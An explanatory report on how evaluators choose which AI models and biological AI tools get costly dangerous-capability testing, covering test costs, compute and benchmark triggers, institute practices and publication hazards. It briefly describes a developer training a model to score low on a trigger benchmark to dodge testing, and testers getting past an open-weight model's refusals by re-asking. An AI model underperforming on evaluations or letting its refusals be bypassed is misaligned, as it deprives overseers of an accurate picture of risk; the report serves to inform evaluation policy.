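# Choosing which AI models receive deeper dangerous-capability testing, and how much of the test design to publish

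## What does deep testing involve, and why must evaluators choose?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a pathogen. Companies that build AI models test their own products before release, and government institutes and independent researchers also run these evaluations. The methods range from automated question sets, which a computer can mark in hours, to laboratory trials that occupy a team for more than a year. Evaluators cannot run the longest tests on every model, so they use quick checks to choose the few that get them. They must also decide how much of the selection rule and the tests to publish.

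A model can have an impressive skill without being dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno says an evaluation should specify the harmful outcome, who is attempting it and what they already have, which obstacle the model weakens, and which obstacles remain. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but it does not supply centrifuges. The same model can therefore pose quite different risks when used by a novice and when used by a well-equipped laboratory.

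Evaluators want to know the best a model can do, since a determined attacker will keep trying after a first failure. Drawing out that best performance, through prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. It matters because a test can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, as *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, explains (Grey and Segerie, 2025). A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up too early. Much of the cost of serious testing comes from working out which explanation is right.

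### The methods, from cheap to costly

The check that takes the least effort is a document review, in which someone reads what the developer has published about a model and judges what it could plausibly do, without testing it. RAND, an American research institute, plans to automate part of this work. According to its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a language model will read the technical descriptions of new tools, do a preliminary risk screening and set priorities for human experts. RAND doesn't estimate how many hours this takes, but reading a technical paper is plainly quicker than testing the model it describes. However, a document review can miss harmful uses that the developer never considered, because the developer will have written nothing about them.

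An automated benchmark puts a fixed set of questions or tasks to the model. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes benchmarks as easily repeatable, usually automated, and comparable across models. Almost all of the cost comes at the start, when specialists write the questions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that VCT, a virology benchmark, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, cost $2.9 million. Once the questions are written, running the benchmark on another model is cheap.

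When a model scored below biologists on a biology benchmark, a company could once take that as evidence that the model posed little risk. That stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so, as METR argues, the scores alone are no longer enough for a risk assessment. To find out what a high score means in practice, evaluators need the more expensive methods.

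In an agent task, the model gets tools and works through a job of many steps without help. The fees for a single attempt are low. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than two dollars each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 in model access fees for running one agent through eight such benchmarks. These were ordinary tasks in areas such as coding and customer service. Harder and more dangerous tasks cost more. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports an average of around $10 and a maximum below $60 for attempts at cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes).

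Testing becomes more expensive because a reliable estimate needs many tasks, many repeats and generous token limits. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The institute warns that this pattern may not hold outside cyber tasks.

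One of AISI's tests shows why repeated attempts matter. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens for each. The model finished the attack in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. With only one attempt, AISI would probably have recorded a failure.

In expert red-teaming, a person plays the attacker instead of giving the model a fixed task. The red-teamer follows up on promising answers and tries to get around the developer's safeguards. Automated versions are under development, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that people still do most of this work. The Forum gives no price, and public cost figures are hard to find. Specialists' time is the scarce resource, since in biology only an expert can tell a correct dangerous answer from a confident wrong one. Red-teaming also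 doesn't show whether an expert who reached a harmful result with the model's help would have reached it without the model.

A human uplift trial measures uplift, or how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or with ordinary resources such as internet search, then compare the results. Some trials test only written plans. Others test laboratory work because, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) stresses, there is a large gap between describing a biological design and carrying it out, especially for people without training.

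The best-documented example of the resources deep testing requires is a trial run in 2025 by Active Site, a research group. METR describes it from the point of view of one of the trial's organisers. The trial took $1.9 million, 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory work, and the full attention of four people for over a year. Its main result was that access to language models did not significantly raise the proportion of novices who completed all the core tasks, which surprised many experts who had seen the benchmark scores.

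The trial costs no more than a large benchmark, but it takes more labour and time. METR names talent, above all skilled operations staff, as the main barrier to running more such trials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of these trials, who said the method is difficult because AI systems change quickly, sometimes in the middle of a study, and participants differ in how well they can use them. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and 12 of the research teams included experts in the subject under test. The field is so small that in later rounds the interviewees kept recommending people already on the list.

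### Why evaluators cannot test everything in depth

Document reviews and automated benchmarks mostly serve as quick, cheap checks that help decide which models need more testing. Deep testing consists of expert red-teaming, serious elicitation and trials with human participants. Agent tasks can serve either purpose, depending on the budget the evaluator allows and how much effort goes into elicitation.

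Time is often a tighter limit than money. According to METR, a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks even after preparation. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Outside evaluators are even more constrained. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that sought proposals for better evaluations in early 2025, observed that they get limited time and model access, and that their results are rushed and uncertain.

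Evaluators therefore triage the models, starting deep testing with those most likely to be dangerous. They rank the models by warning signs, which are observable features that count as evidence of danger, such as a high benchmark score or the amount of computing power used in training. This ranking can produce a false alarm, which wastes weeks of expert time on a harmless model. A miss, or false negative, is worse, because a dangerous model passes the screen and nobody looks at it again before release.

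The main question is therefore how well cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones, and Open Philanthropy listed it among the open research questions. METR proposes running uplift trials perhaps twice a year to check whether benchmark results still mean what evaluators think they mean. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a second or third model is fairly easy once the volunteers are in place. Between trials, evaluators would run only the benchmarks on each new model. METR's condition is that the developer must be able to tighten safeguards after release if a later trial turns out badly, which is impossible with some models.

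### General-purpose models and biological AI tools

A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, handles many kinds of task, such as drafting contracts, fixing programs and answering questions about virology. Most of the strongest models run on their developers' own servers, so developers can watch how people use them, block certain requests and withdraw access.

A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, for example to design proteins or predict their properties. Its output is typically a sequence or a score, and users need training to make use of it. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, in slides that accompany the *Global Risk Index* (2026), calls such tools "a different threat surface" from language models. Safeguards are part of the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that these models have no representation of a user's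 intent and cannot refuse a request, so controls have to come from outside the model.

A question-and-answer benchmark is no use for a system that does not converse, and a trial with novices would reveal little about a tool that only specialists can operate. Evaluators would instead need to give such a tool to teams of experts. METR expects these studies to be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

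There are many biological AI tools because each does a narrow task and biology has many such tasks. The tools are often small, and a university group can train a useful one with a fraction of the computing power that a leading language model needs. Developers often release them openly, as scientists customarily publish what others need to reproduce a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that monitoring and revocation then stop working, because they depend on the developer's control of the system. Evaluators who deeply test a tool after that point can still warn governments, but the released copies cannot be recalled.

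Most of these tools probably do not need deep testing. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) stresses that the tools differ in risk, and it sets aside many defensive and analytic ones to concentrate on those that contribute materially to biological design and engineering. Because there are hundreds of candidates and few experts, evaluators usually have to base their first selection on documents.

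### Who chooses, and what they publish

Developers are the first to choose which models to test, and they have the earliest and fullest access to them. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* notes that many developers have published safety frameworks committing them to test their systems for dangerous biological capabilities. However, Open Philanthropy points out that developers also have an incentive to play down the risks. Government institutes such as AISI pick models from several companies using their own criteria. Independent researchers test some of the systems that neither developers nor government institutes cover. For example, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have assessed 57 advanced biological AI tools for potential misuse.

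All evaluators must then decide what to publish. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require some public reporting of safety evaluations. Yet Paskov and colleagues found that published uplift studies often leave out important details of their methods for safety reasons. The teams behind 3 of the 16 studies they examined did not expect to publish, for proprietary or security reasons.

Two kinds of risk explain this caution. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. An attention hazard is a risk from drawing notice to a harmful possibility, even without adding new detail. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its description of its *AI-Bio Workstream* that writing about AI and biological threats can create both, and it publishes such material only after expert review.

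The choice of models and the choice of what to publish also affect each other. Suppose an institute announces that it will test in depth every model that scores above 60% on a named biology benchmark, and a developer's new model scores 63%. The developer could leave some virology out of the training data until the score falls to 58%. If that makes the model less capable, the rule has done some good. Or the developer could train the model to do badly on that style of question without reducing its underlying capability. In both cases, an outsider sees a score of 58% and the model avoids in-depth testing.

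If the institute keeps its rule secret, the developer no longer knows what score to aim for. But outsiders also can't check whether the institute applied the rule evenly, or tell whether it skipped a model because of a low score or because its biologists were too busy to test it.

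## Which warning signs bring a model forward for testing?

Evaluators usually look at several warning signs rather than a single published cut-off like the imaginary 60% rule: the computing power used in training, the model's scores on standard tests, its training data, how easily people can get access to it, and how far it improves on earlier models. All of these cost far less to check than a trial with volunteers. None of them measures danger directly, so it matters what each one can miss.

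### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens in the training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. Developers can calculate this before training begins, when they need to know how many chips to pay for.

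Compute became a warning sign because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using it in regulation because it correlates with capability and risk, is quantifiable, and can be known early by developers and verified by outsiders. A benchmark score is available only after training and depends on how hard the tester tries. But Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, since compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Regulators can reasonably require a developer that crosses the threshold to notify them or evaluate the model. The evaluation results should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

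Using the threshold only to select models for evaluation limits the damage from errors. A developer whose harmless model crosses it has to pay for an evaluation, but would lose the product if crossing the threshold led straight to a ban.

Legislators have mostly used compute in this way, although the numbers differ and one US order uses a benchmark instead.

| Law or order | Trigger | What follows | Status in October 2026 |
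|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a transparency report; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
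| US order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The developer had to report its plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US order 14409 | A classified score on a cyber benchmark | Participating developers give the government early access | Signed in June 2026; voluntary |

In the EU, crossing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the legal term for a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line. An annex to the act lists seven criteria for that decision:

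- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
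- the number of registered end users

SB 53 sets a training-compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must assess their models for catastrophic risk and publish summaries of the results. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the models.

A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so a model from early 2023 already exceeds the EU threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above it. No institute could run uplift trials on that many models, so anyone who first selects models by compute needs a second filter.

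A model can also come close to the leaders while staying under the EU's compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. The formula yields about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek built its later models R1 and V3.1 on V3, and the extra training would have had to triple the total to reach 10^25. The US government nevertheless chose both for a full evaluation in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they lagged behind the best American models, especially on software and cyber tasks. The compute threshold therefore did not miss an exceptionally dangerous model in this case, but a regulator who looked only at compute would not have examined either one.

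Training compute also leaves out the computing power used to run a model, which can improve its performance. In AISI's cyber tests, success rose each time the token budget doubled.

### Why compute works less well for biological tools

Executive Order 14110 set a separate training-compute threshold for biological AI models, 10^23 operations, because they are much smaller than language models. Even though this was a thousand times lower than the order's general threshold, Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it, and none that reached the EU's threshold of 10^25.

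Halstead, who wrote for the research centre GovAI, doubts that a better number would fix the problem. Language models are fairly similar, and extra compute tends to improve all of them at the same broad range of tasks, whereas biological AI tools do very different jobs from one another. A small tool that predicts one sensitive property may deserve more attention than a large tool that predicts a harmless one, but a ranking by compute would put the large tool first. He calls it an open question how well compute tracks the capability and risk of these tools, now or in future.

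Halstead proposes that governments regularly review the published literature on biological AI tools for evidence of dangerous capabilities, and use the results to decide what to test next. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience have since scored tools on this kind of evidence. Halstead prefers to start with the literature rather than red-teaming because red-teaming a biological design tool might produce dangerous information that nobody had before, whereas red-teaming a chatbot usually checks whether it will reveal something experts already know. Finding out whether the new information was correct might also require a hazardous experiment.

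The EU criteria mention biological sequences but do little to fill this gap. They apply only to general-purpose models, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines a model normally has to generate language, images or video to count as one. A tool that outputs only protein sequences would usually not qualify. Halstead expects the act to cover future systems that combine a language model with advanced biological capabilities.

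### Benchmark scores

Unlike training compute, benchmarks measure what a model can do. They are also convenient, since developers usually publish scores on the day they release a model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, suggests testing a model whenever it exceeds the previous best on general capability benchmarks, even if its developer is still training it.

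Models with similar scores on general benchmarks can differ widely in dangerous capabilities. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, they scored 21% and 57%. Both models were so close to the maximum science score that there was little room for a gap between them.

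In the same assessment, GLM-5.2's overall capabilities resembled those of an American model released in December 2025, but its cyber capabilities resembled those of one released in February 2026. Relying on an overall score would therefore have caused the opposite error, making GLM-5.2 seem slightly less urgent to test than its cyber skills warranted.

Scores from developers need particular care. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's own tests (2026), some of which used non-public questions, V4 Pro performed like a model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had chosen which results to report, while CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance and so could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

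For triage, a missing score is a more serious problem than an inflated one because a model that needs deeper testing can be overlooked. For example, Z.ai reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2, although CAISI judged that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released. An inflated score may lead an institute to spend weeks testing a model that doesn't need it.

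The US government has gone furthest in making a benchmark a formal trigger for testing. Under order 14409, security agencies are building a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are expected to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision.

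This trigger has a clear advantage over compute because it measures the capability the government is worried about. But it covers only cyber, so a model with modest hacking skills and unusual ability in virology would not set it off.

### Training data

Training data matters because a model that has learned nothing about a subject should be worse at it. The link is especially close for biological AI tools, since the kind of data largely determines what a tool can predict or design. Executive Order 14110 set a separate biological threshold for this reason.

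Training on biological data is far too broad a sign of danger. Halstead judges that most AI-enabled biological tools present limited risks, and medical research depends on many of them. An evaluator who flagged every model trained on biological sequences would flag nearly the whole field. Among general-purpose models, the sign could instead miss dangerous ones, because evaluators usually can't see the training data. The AI Act requires developers to publish only a summary of their training content, which won't necessarily reveal whether it included a particular set of virology papers.

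Some developers remove hazardous material from their training data, but this may not justify skipping deep testing. In research from October 2026, AISI found that this kind of filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Someone with the weights and the missing data may be able to train the capability back in. Filtering is therefore a weaker reason to skip testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that stays on its developer's servers.

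### Open weights and ease of access

How easily people can obtain a model affects how many of them can use a dangerous capability and whether the developer can stop them, but not what the model can do. As with biological AI tools, the developer loses that control once it releases the weights. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act and its accompanying code of practice have significant gaps on this point.

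The safeguards that remain in an open-weight model are often weak. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but that testers got past this by asking again a few times. Price matters too. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheapest model was much less capable, but an attacker can afford to run it many times.

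Open weights alone cannot serve as a warning sign, because developers have released many weak models this way. Evaluators therefore also estimate capability and look at the strongest open models. Popularity is a poor substitute for that estimate. CAISI found that, a month after its release, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had over the same period. Few people will casually misuse a model with few downloads, but a determined group needs only one copy to misuse it.

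Closed models can be easier to reproduce than they seem, particularly in biology, where researchers publish detailed descriptions of their methods. AISI has begun testing whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If they can, keeping a model's weights private may not prevent others from gaining its capabilities.

### A jump over earlier models

A new model that performs no better than one already tested in depth will probably bring few surprises. A model that is much better may have crossed a threshold since anyone last looked. AISI built its 2024 testing plan around this idea, with three levels of effort:

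- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
- Standard tests follow if the light ones suggest a relevant increase over the previous best model. They add manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests follow a significant jump or a worrying result in the standard tests. They include full red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

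AISI described these levels as an ideal it was working towards, and did not say how often a light test would miss something a deeper one would find.

To recognise a jump, evaluators need a common scale for models that took different tests. CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* a capability level θ_i and each task *j* a difficulty level δ_j, and estimates both from the record of successes and failures. The probability that the model solves the task is

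p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI sets the scale so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

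A combined score can still obscure a large gain in one area. CAISI gave equal weight to five areas, including cyber and mathematics, so a model that improved sharply in cyber alone would rise much less on the overall scale. CAISI and AISI now also estimate cyber capability separately.

The apparent size of a jump in capability also depends on the test budget, and AISI reports that a higher budget changes how fast frontier models seem to improve. A model can improve after an institute has finished testing it, so AISI's plan calls for new tests when a developer adds tools or fine-tuning access, or when outsiders find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

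Looking for jumps also draws attention to the leading model and away from those behind it. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the best American models. But it completed the simulated 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to release its weights within days. Kimi K3 was a large jump for anyone without access to the closed models, even though it did not surpass the best existing model.

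### How the UK institute chooses

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reports that in February 2024 the institute lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It chose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities, using inputs such as training compute and expected accessibility. It called these inputs proxies and intended to develop more rigorous estimates.

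By October 2024, AISI had shifted its focus to systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models, using compute as one way to find them. It admitted that this "could miss other systems that may pose risk" and again promised a better method. The change matters because a model can be risky without being among the most capable overall, for example if it is specialised, cheap to run or easy to modify.

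AISI gives a more specific reason for its choice in its 2026 comparison of open-weight models. It selected GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber capability when it was released. This criterion considers both access and likely capability in one dangerous field, so it fits the risk better than compute does. However, AISI doesn't explain how it identified the candidates or give a threshold that an outsider could apply to the next model. It may have the promised method internally, but it still explains its choices publicly only one evaluation at a time.

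The comparison used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. Overall, AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

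That finding is a practical reason to keep testing the leading open models. If the gap holds, capabilities that AISI finds in a closed model today may be available without safeguards within a year. AISI warns that this may not apply to the large jumps of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results cover only cyber capabilities, so they cannot support a claim about biology.

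### How CAISI chooses

CAISI's published evaluations from 2025 and 2026 focus on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported on DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models for comparison. It then reported on Kimi K2 Thinking in December, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs CAISI to research and publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and NIST presented the first DeepSeek report as a response to that instruction. Among Chinese models, CAISI seems to choose by capability. It described Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release, V4 Pro as the most capable it had evaluated so far, and GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model from any country at its release.

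A model's nationality is not evidence of dangerous capability. The first DeepSeek report also compared prices, adoption and agreement with Chinese government narratives, which have little to do with whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Still, the later choices of which models to test would have been reasonable under a rule that ignored nationality, because the strongest open-weight models of this period were often Chinese, and nobody can enforce an open-weight model's safeguards after release.

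Most of CAISI's work is not public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* counts more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The reports on Chinese models account for only a few of these. The Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented order 14409. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the halt had either ended or did not cover Chinese models.

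Outsiders have even less information about how models are selected under order 14409. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the government will share its threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the accompanying voluntary framework either.

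### Do institutes test the riskiest models or the available ones?

All these criteria assume that an institute can get access to the model it wants to test. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a general legal power to demand that access. CAISI reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A sceptic could say that the institutes test whatever developers hand over and describe the resulting selection as a judgement about risk.

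An institute can usually test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from a public website and ran them on its own servers, so the companies could not have prevented the test. For closed models, the five companies with agreements include the developers of many of the strongest ones. An institute that ranked models by capability alone would therefore choose many of the same systems as one that relied on agreements.

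The objection is much stronger for models that are neither open nor offered for testing. A company might use a powerful system internally for months without showing it to anyone outside, or a developer with weaker safeguards might decline to cooperate. An institute could buy ordinary access to a released model, but it would then be testing the safeguards along with the capability. Cooperating companies often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so the most cooperative developers may be tested most thoroughly.

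Access also affects how deeply a model is tested. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted before its weights were released. They estimated its overall cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was more uncertain than those for other models. CAISI had the weights for GLM-5.2 but left the model's built-in refusals in place, even though a malicious user could remove them.

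Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no federal agency or AI company is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, and that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. More money lets an institute test more of the models it can access, but doesn't give it access to models that developers withhold.

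Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission's AI Office has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, under Article 92 of the AI Act. It may do so when a developer's documents are not enough to judge its compliance with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts to run the tests and request access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

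This power weakens the objection for any closed general-purpose model on the EU market, because testing no longer requires the developer's consent. It weakens the objection less for models that a company uses only internally, which generally fall outside the act. It also doesn't provide the specialists needed for testing.

For biological AI tools, the main difficulty is usually choosing which of the many open ones to test, rather than getting access. The legal triggers now in force barely help with that choice. SB 53 starts at a level of compute far above that of any known biological tool, the EU criteria apply only to general-purpose models, and order 14409 measures cyber capability.

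## How were 1,131 biological AI tools narrowed to 13?

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience tried to make this choice for the whole field of biological AI tools. Their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which Toby Webster and colleagues published in September 2025, started with 1,131 tools and rated 13 of them Red, its highest rating. Most of the narrowing happened before any tool was scored for risk.

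| Stage | Tools left | Share of the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 1,131 | 100% |
| Shortlist of tools with potential frontier capabilities | 367 | 32% |
| Finalists | 57 | 5% |
| Red rating | 13 | 1% |

The team set aside 1,074 of the 1,131 tools and scored the remaining 57, so its selection method matters as much as its scoring method.

### Choosing the finalists

The team first defined eight categories of tool:

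- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- experimental design, simulation and automation

These are ordinary fields of research. A viral vector, for example, is a virus that scientists have altered to carry genes into cells, and many gene therapies use one. Each category can contain both harmless and worrying tools, so a tool's category isn't enough to judge it by.

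The team then gathered tools in three ways. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports 890 tools from a literature search, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from targeted searches, across 76 countries. Since almost four-fifths of the tools came from the literature, the list favours developers who publish. A tool that a company built for its own use would probably appear only if one of the experts knew about it. That gap is tolerable if the concern is strangers downloading tools, but it is serious for assessing the risk of theft or misuse by an employee.

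The first cut left 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities, meaning they might be among the most advanced of their kind. Keeping only these tools saves effort but, like AISI's focus on the most capable models, can miss risky systems that are less advanced. An older biological tool with clear instructions may be more useful to a poorly trained person than the latest one.

For the second cut, from 367 tools to 57, the team wanted what Zakaria's slides call a "minimal set" of frontier tools. It tried to balance a diversity of tasks within each category, a variety of tool types and architectures, and different misuse-relevant capabilities. If two shortlisted tools do nearly the same job equally well, a team that wants variety will take only one, although the other is just as risky.

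The count of 13 Red tools therefore covers only the finalists, and the second cut left out 310 other shortlisted tools. If one in twenty of those would have scored Red, there would be 15 or 16 more, more than doubling the total. If they scored Red as often as the finalists did, there would be about 71 more. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the team did not choose its finalists at random and may well have kept the most capable tool of each kind. But the true number of high-risk tools could be several times 13 even if every score is correct.

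A small set of finalists can leave out many protein engineering models. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that this category had the most items needing immediate action in the Index. Because the Index doesn't name its finalists, they built a substitute list from data Epoch AI compiled. That dataset held 361 protein engineering models, more than six times the number of finalists in all eight categories combined, yet it lacked some influential protein models and classed others as general-purpose. Theirs was a three-day hackathon project, but any inventory of this field has the same problem, because its length depends on what its compilers count as a biological tool.

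Choosing tools for variety suits a survey of the field better than a warning list. An evaluator wanting a fuller list could go back to the shortlist and look for tools similar to the 13 rated Red. This would take much less work than scoring all 310, because the assessors already know which features led to a Red rating.

### How the score works

The team assessed each finalist's misuse-relevant capability, meaning what the tool can do that might help someone cause harm. They also assessed its maturity and availability, meaning how well developed it is and how easily people can get it. They then combined the two assessments into a composite score.

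An invented example shows why they need both. Suppose assessors rate capability from 1 to 5, rate maturity and availability from 1 to 5, and multiply the results. A score of 15 or more is Red, 8 to 14 is Amber, and anything lower needs no immediate action. (This scale and its cut-offs are made up for illustration and are not the Index's own.)

Tool A redesigns enzymes for industry. Its developers have confirmed in the laboratory that its designs work, and one of its functions could also serve a harmful purpose, so the assessors give it 4 for capability. The developers run it only for a few collaborators, so it gets 2 for maturity and availability. The composite score is 8, which makes it Amber. A year later the developers put the weights online. Its maturity and availability rating rises to 4, the composite rises to 16, and the tool becomes Red, although its capabilities haven't changed.

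Tool B is a simple program that sorts harmless proteins into families. It gets 1 for capability, and 5 for maturity and availability because anyone can download it. Multiplying the two ratings gives a composite score of 5, and keeps harmless tools near the bottom even when many people use them. If the assessors had added the ratings instead, Tool B would have scored 6, the same as Tool A before its release.

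The example also shows that a tool's colour can depend on one assessor's rating. If a second assessor gave Tool A 3 for capability after reading the same paper, the released version would score 12 and stay Amber. Evaluators using such a ranking should therefore treat tools just below the cutoff almost like those just above it, and look at the two ratings separately. A capable tool with restricted access may deserve testing before an equally capable one that is already public, because its developer can still act on the result.

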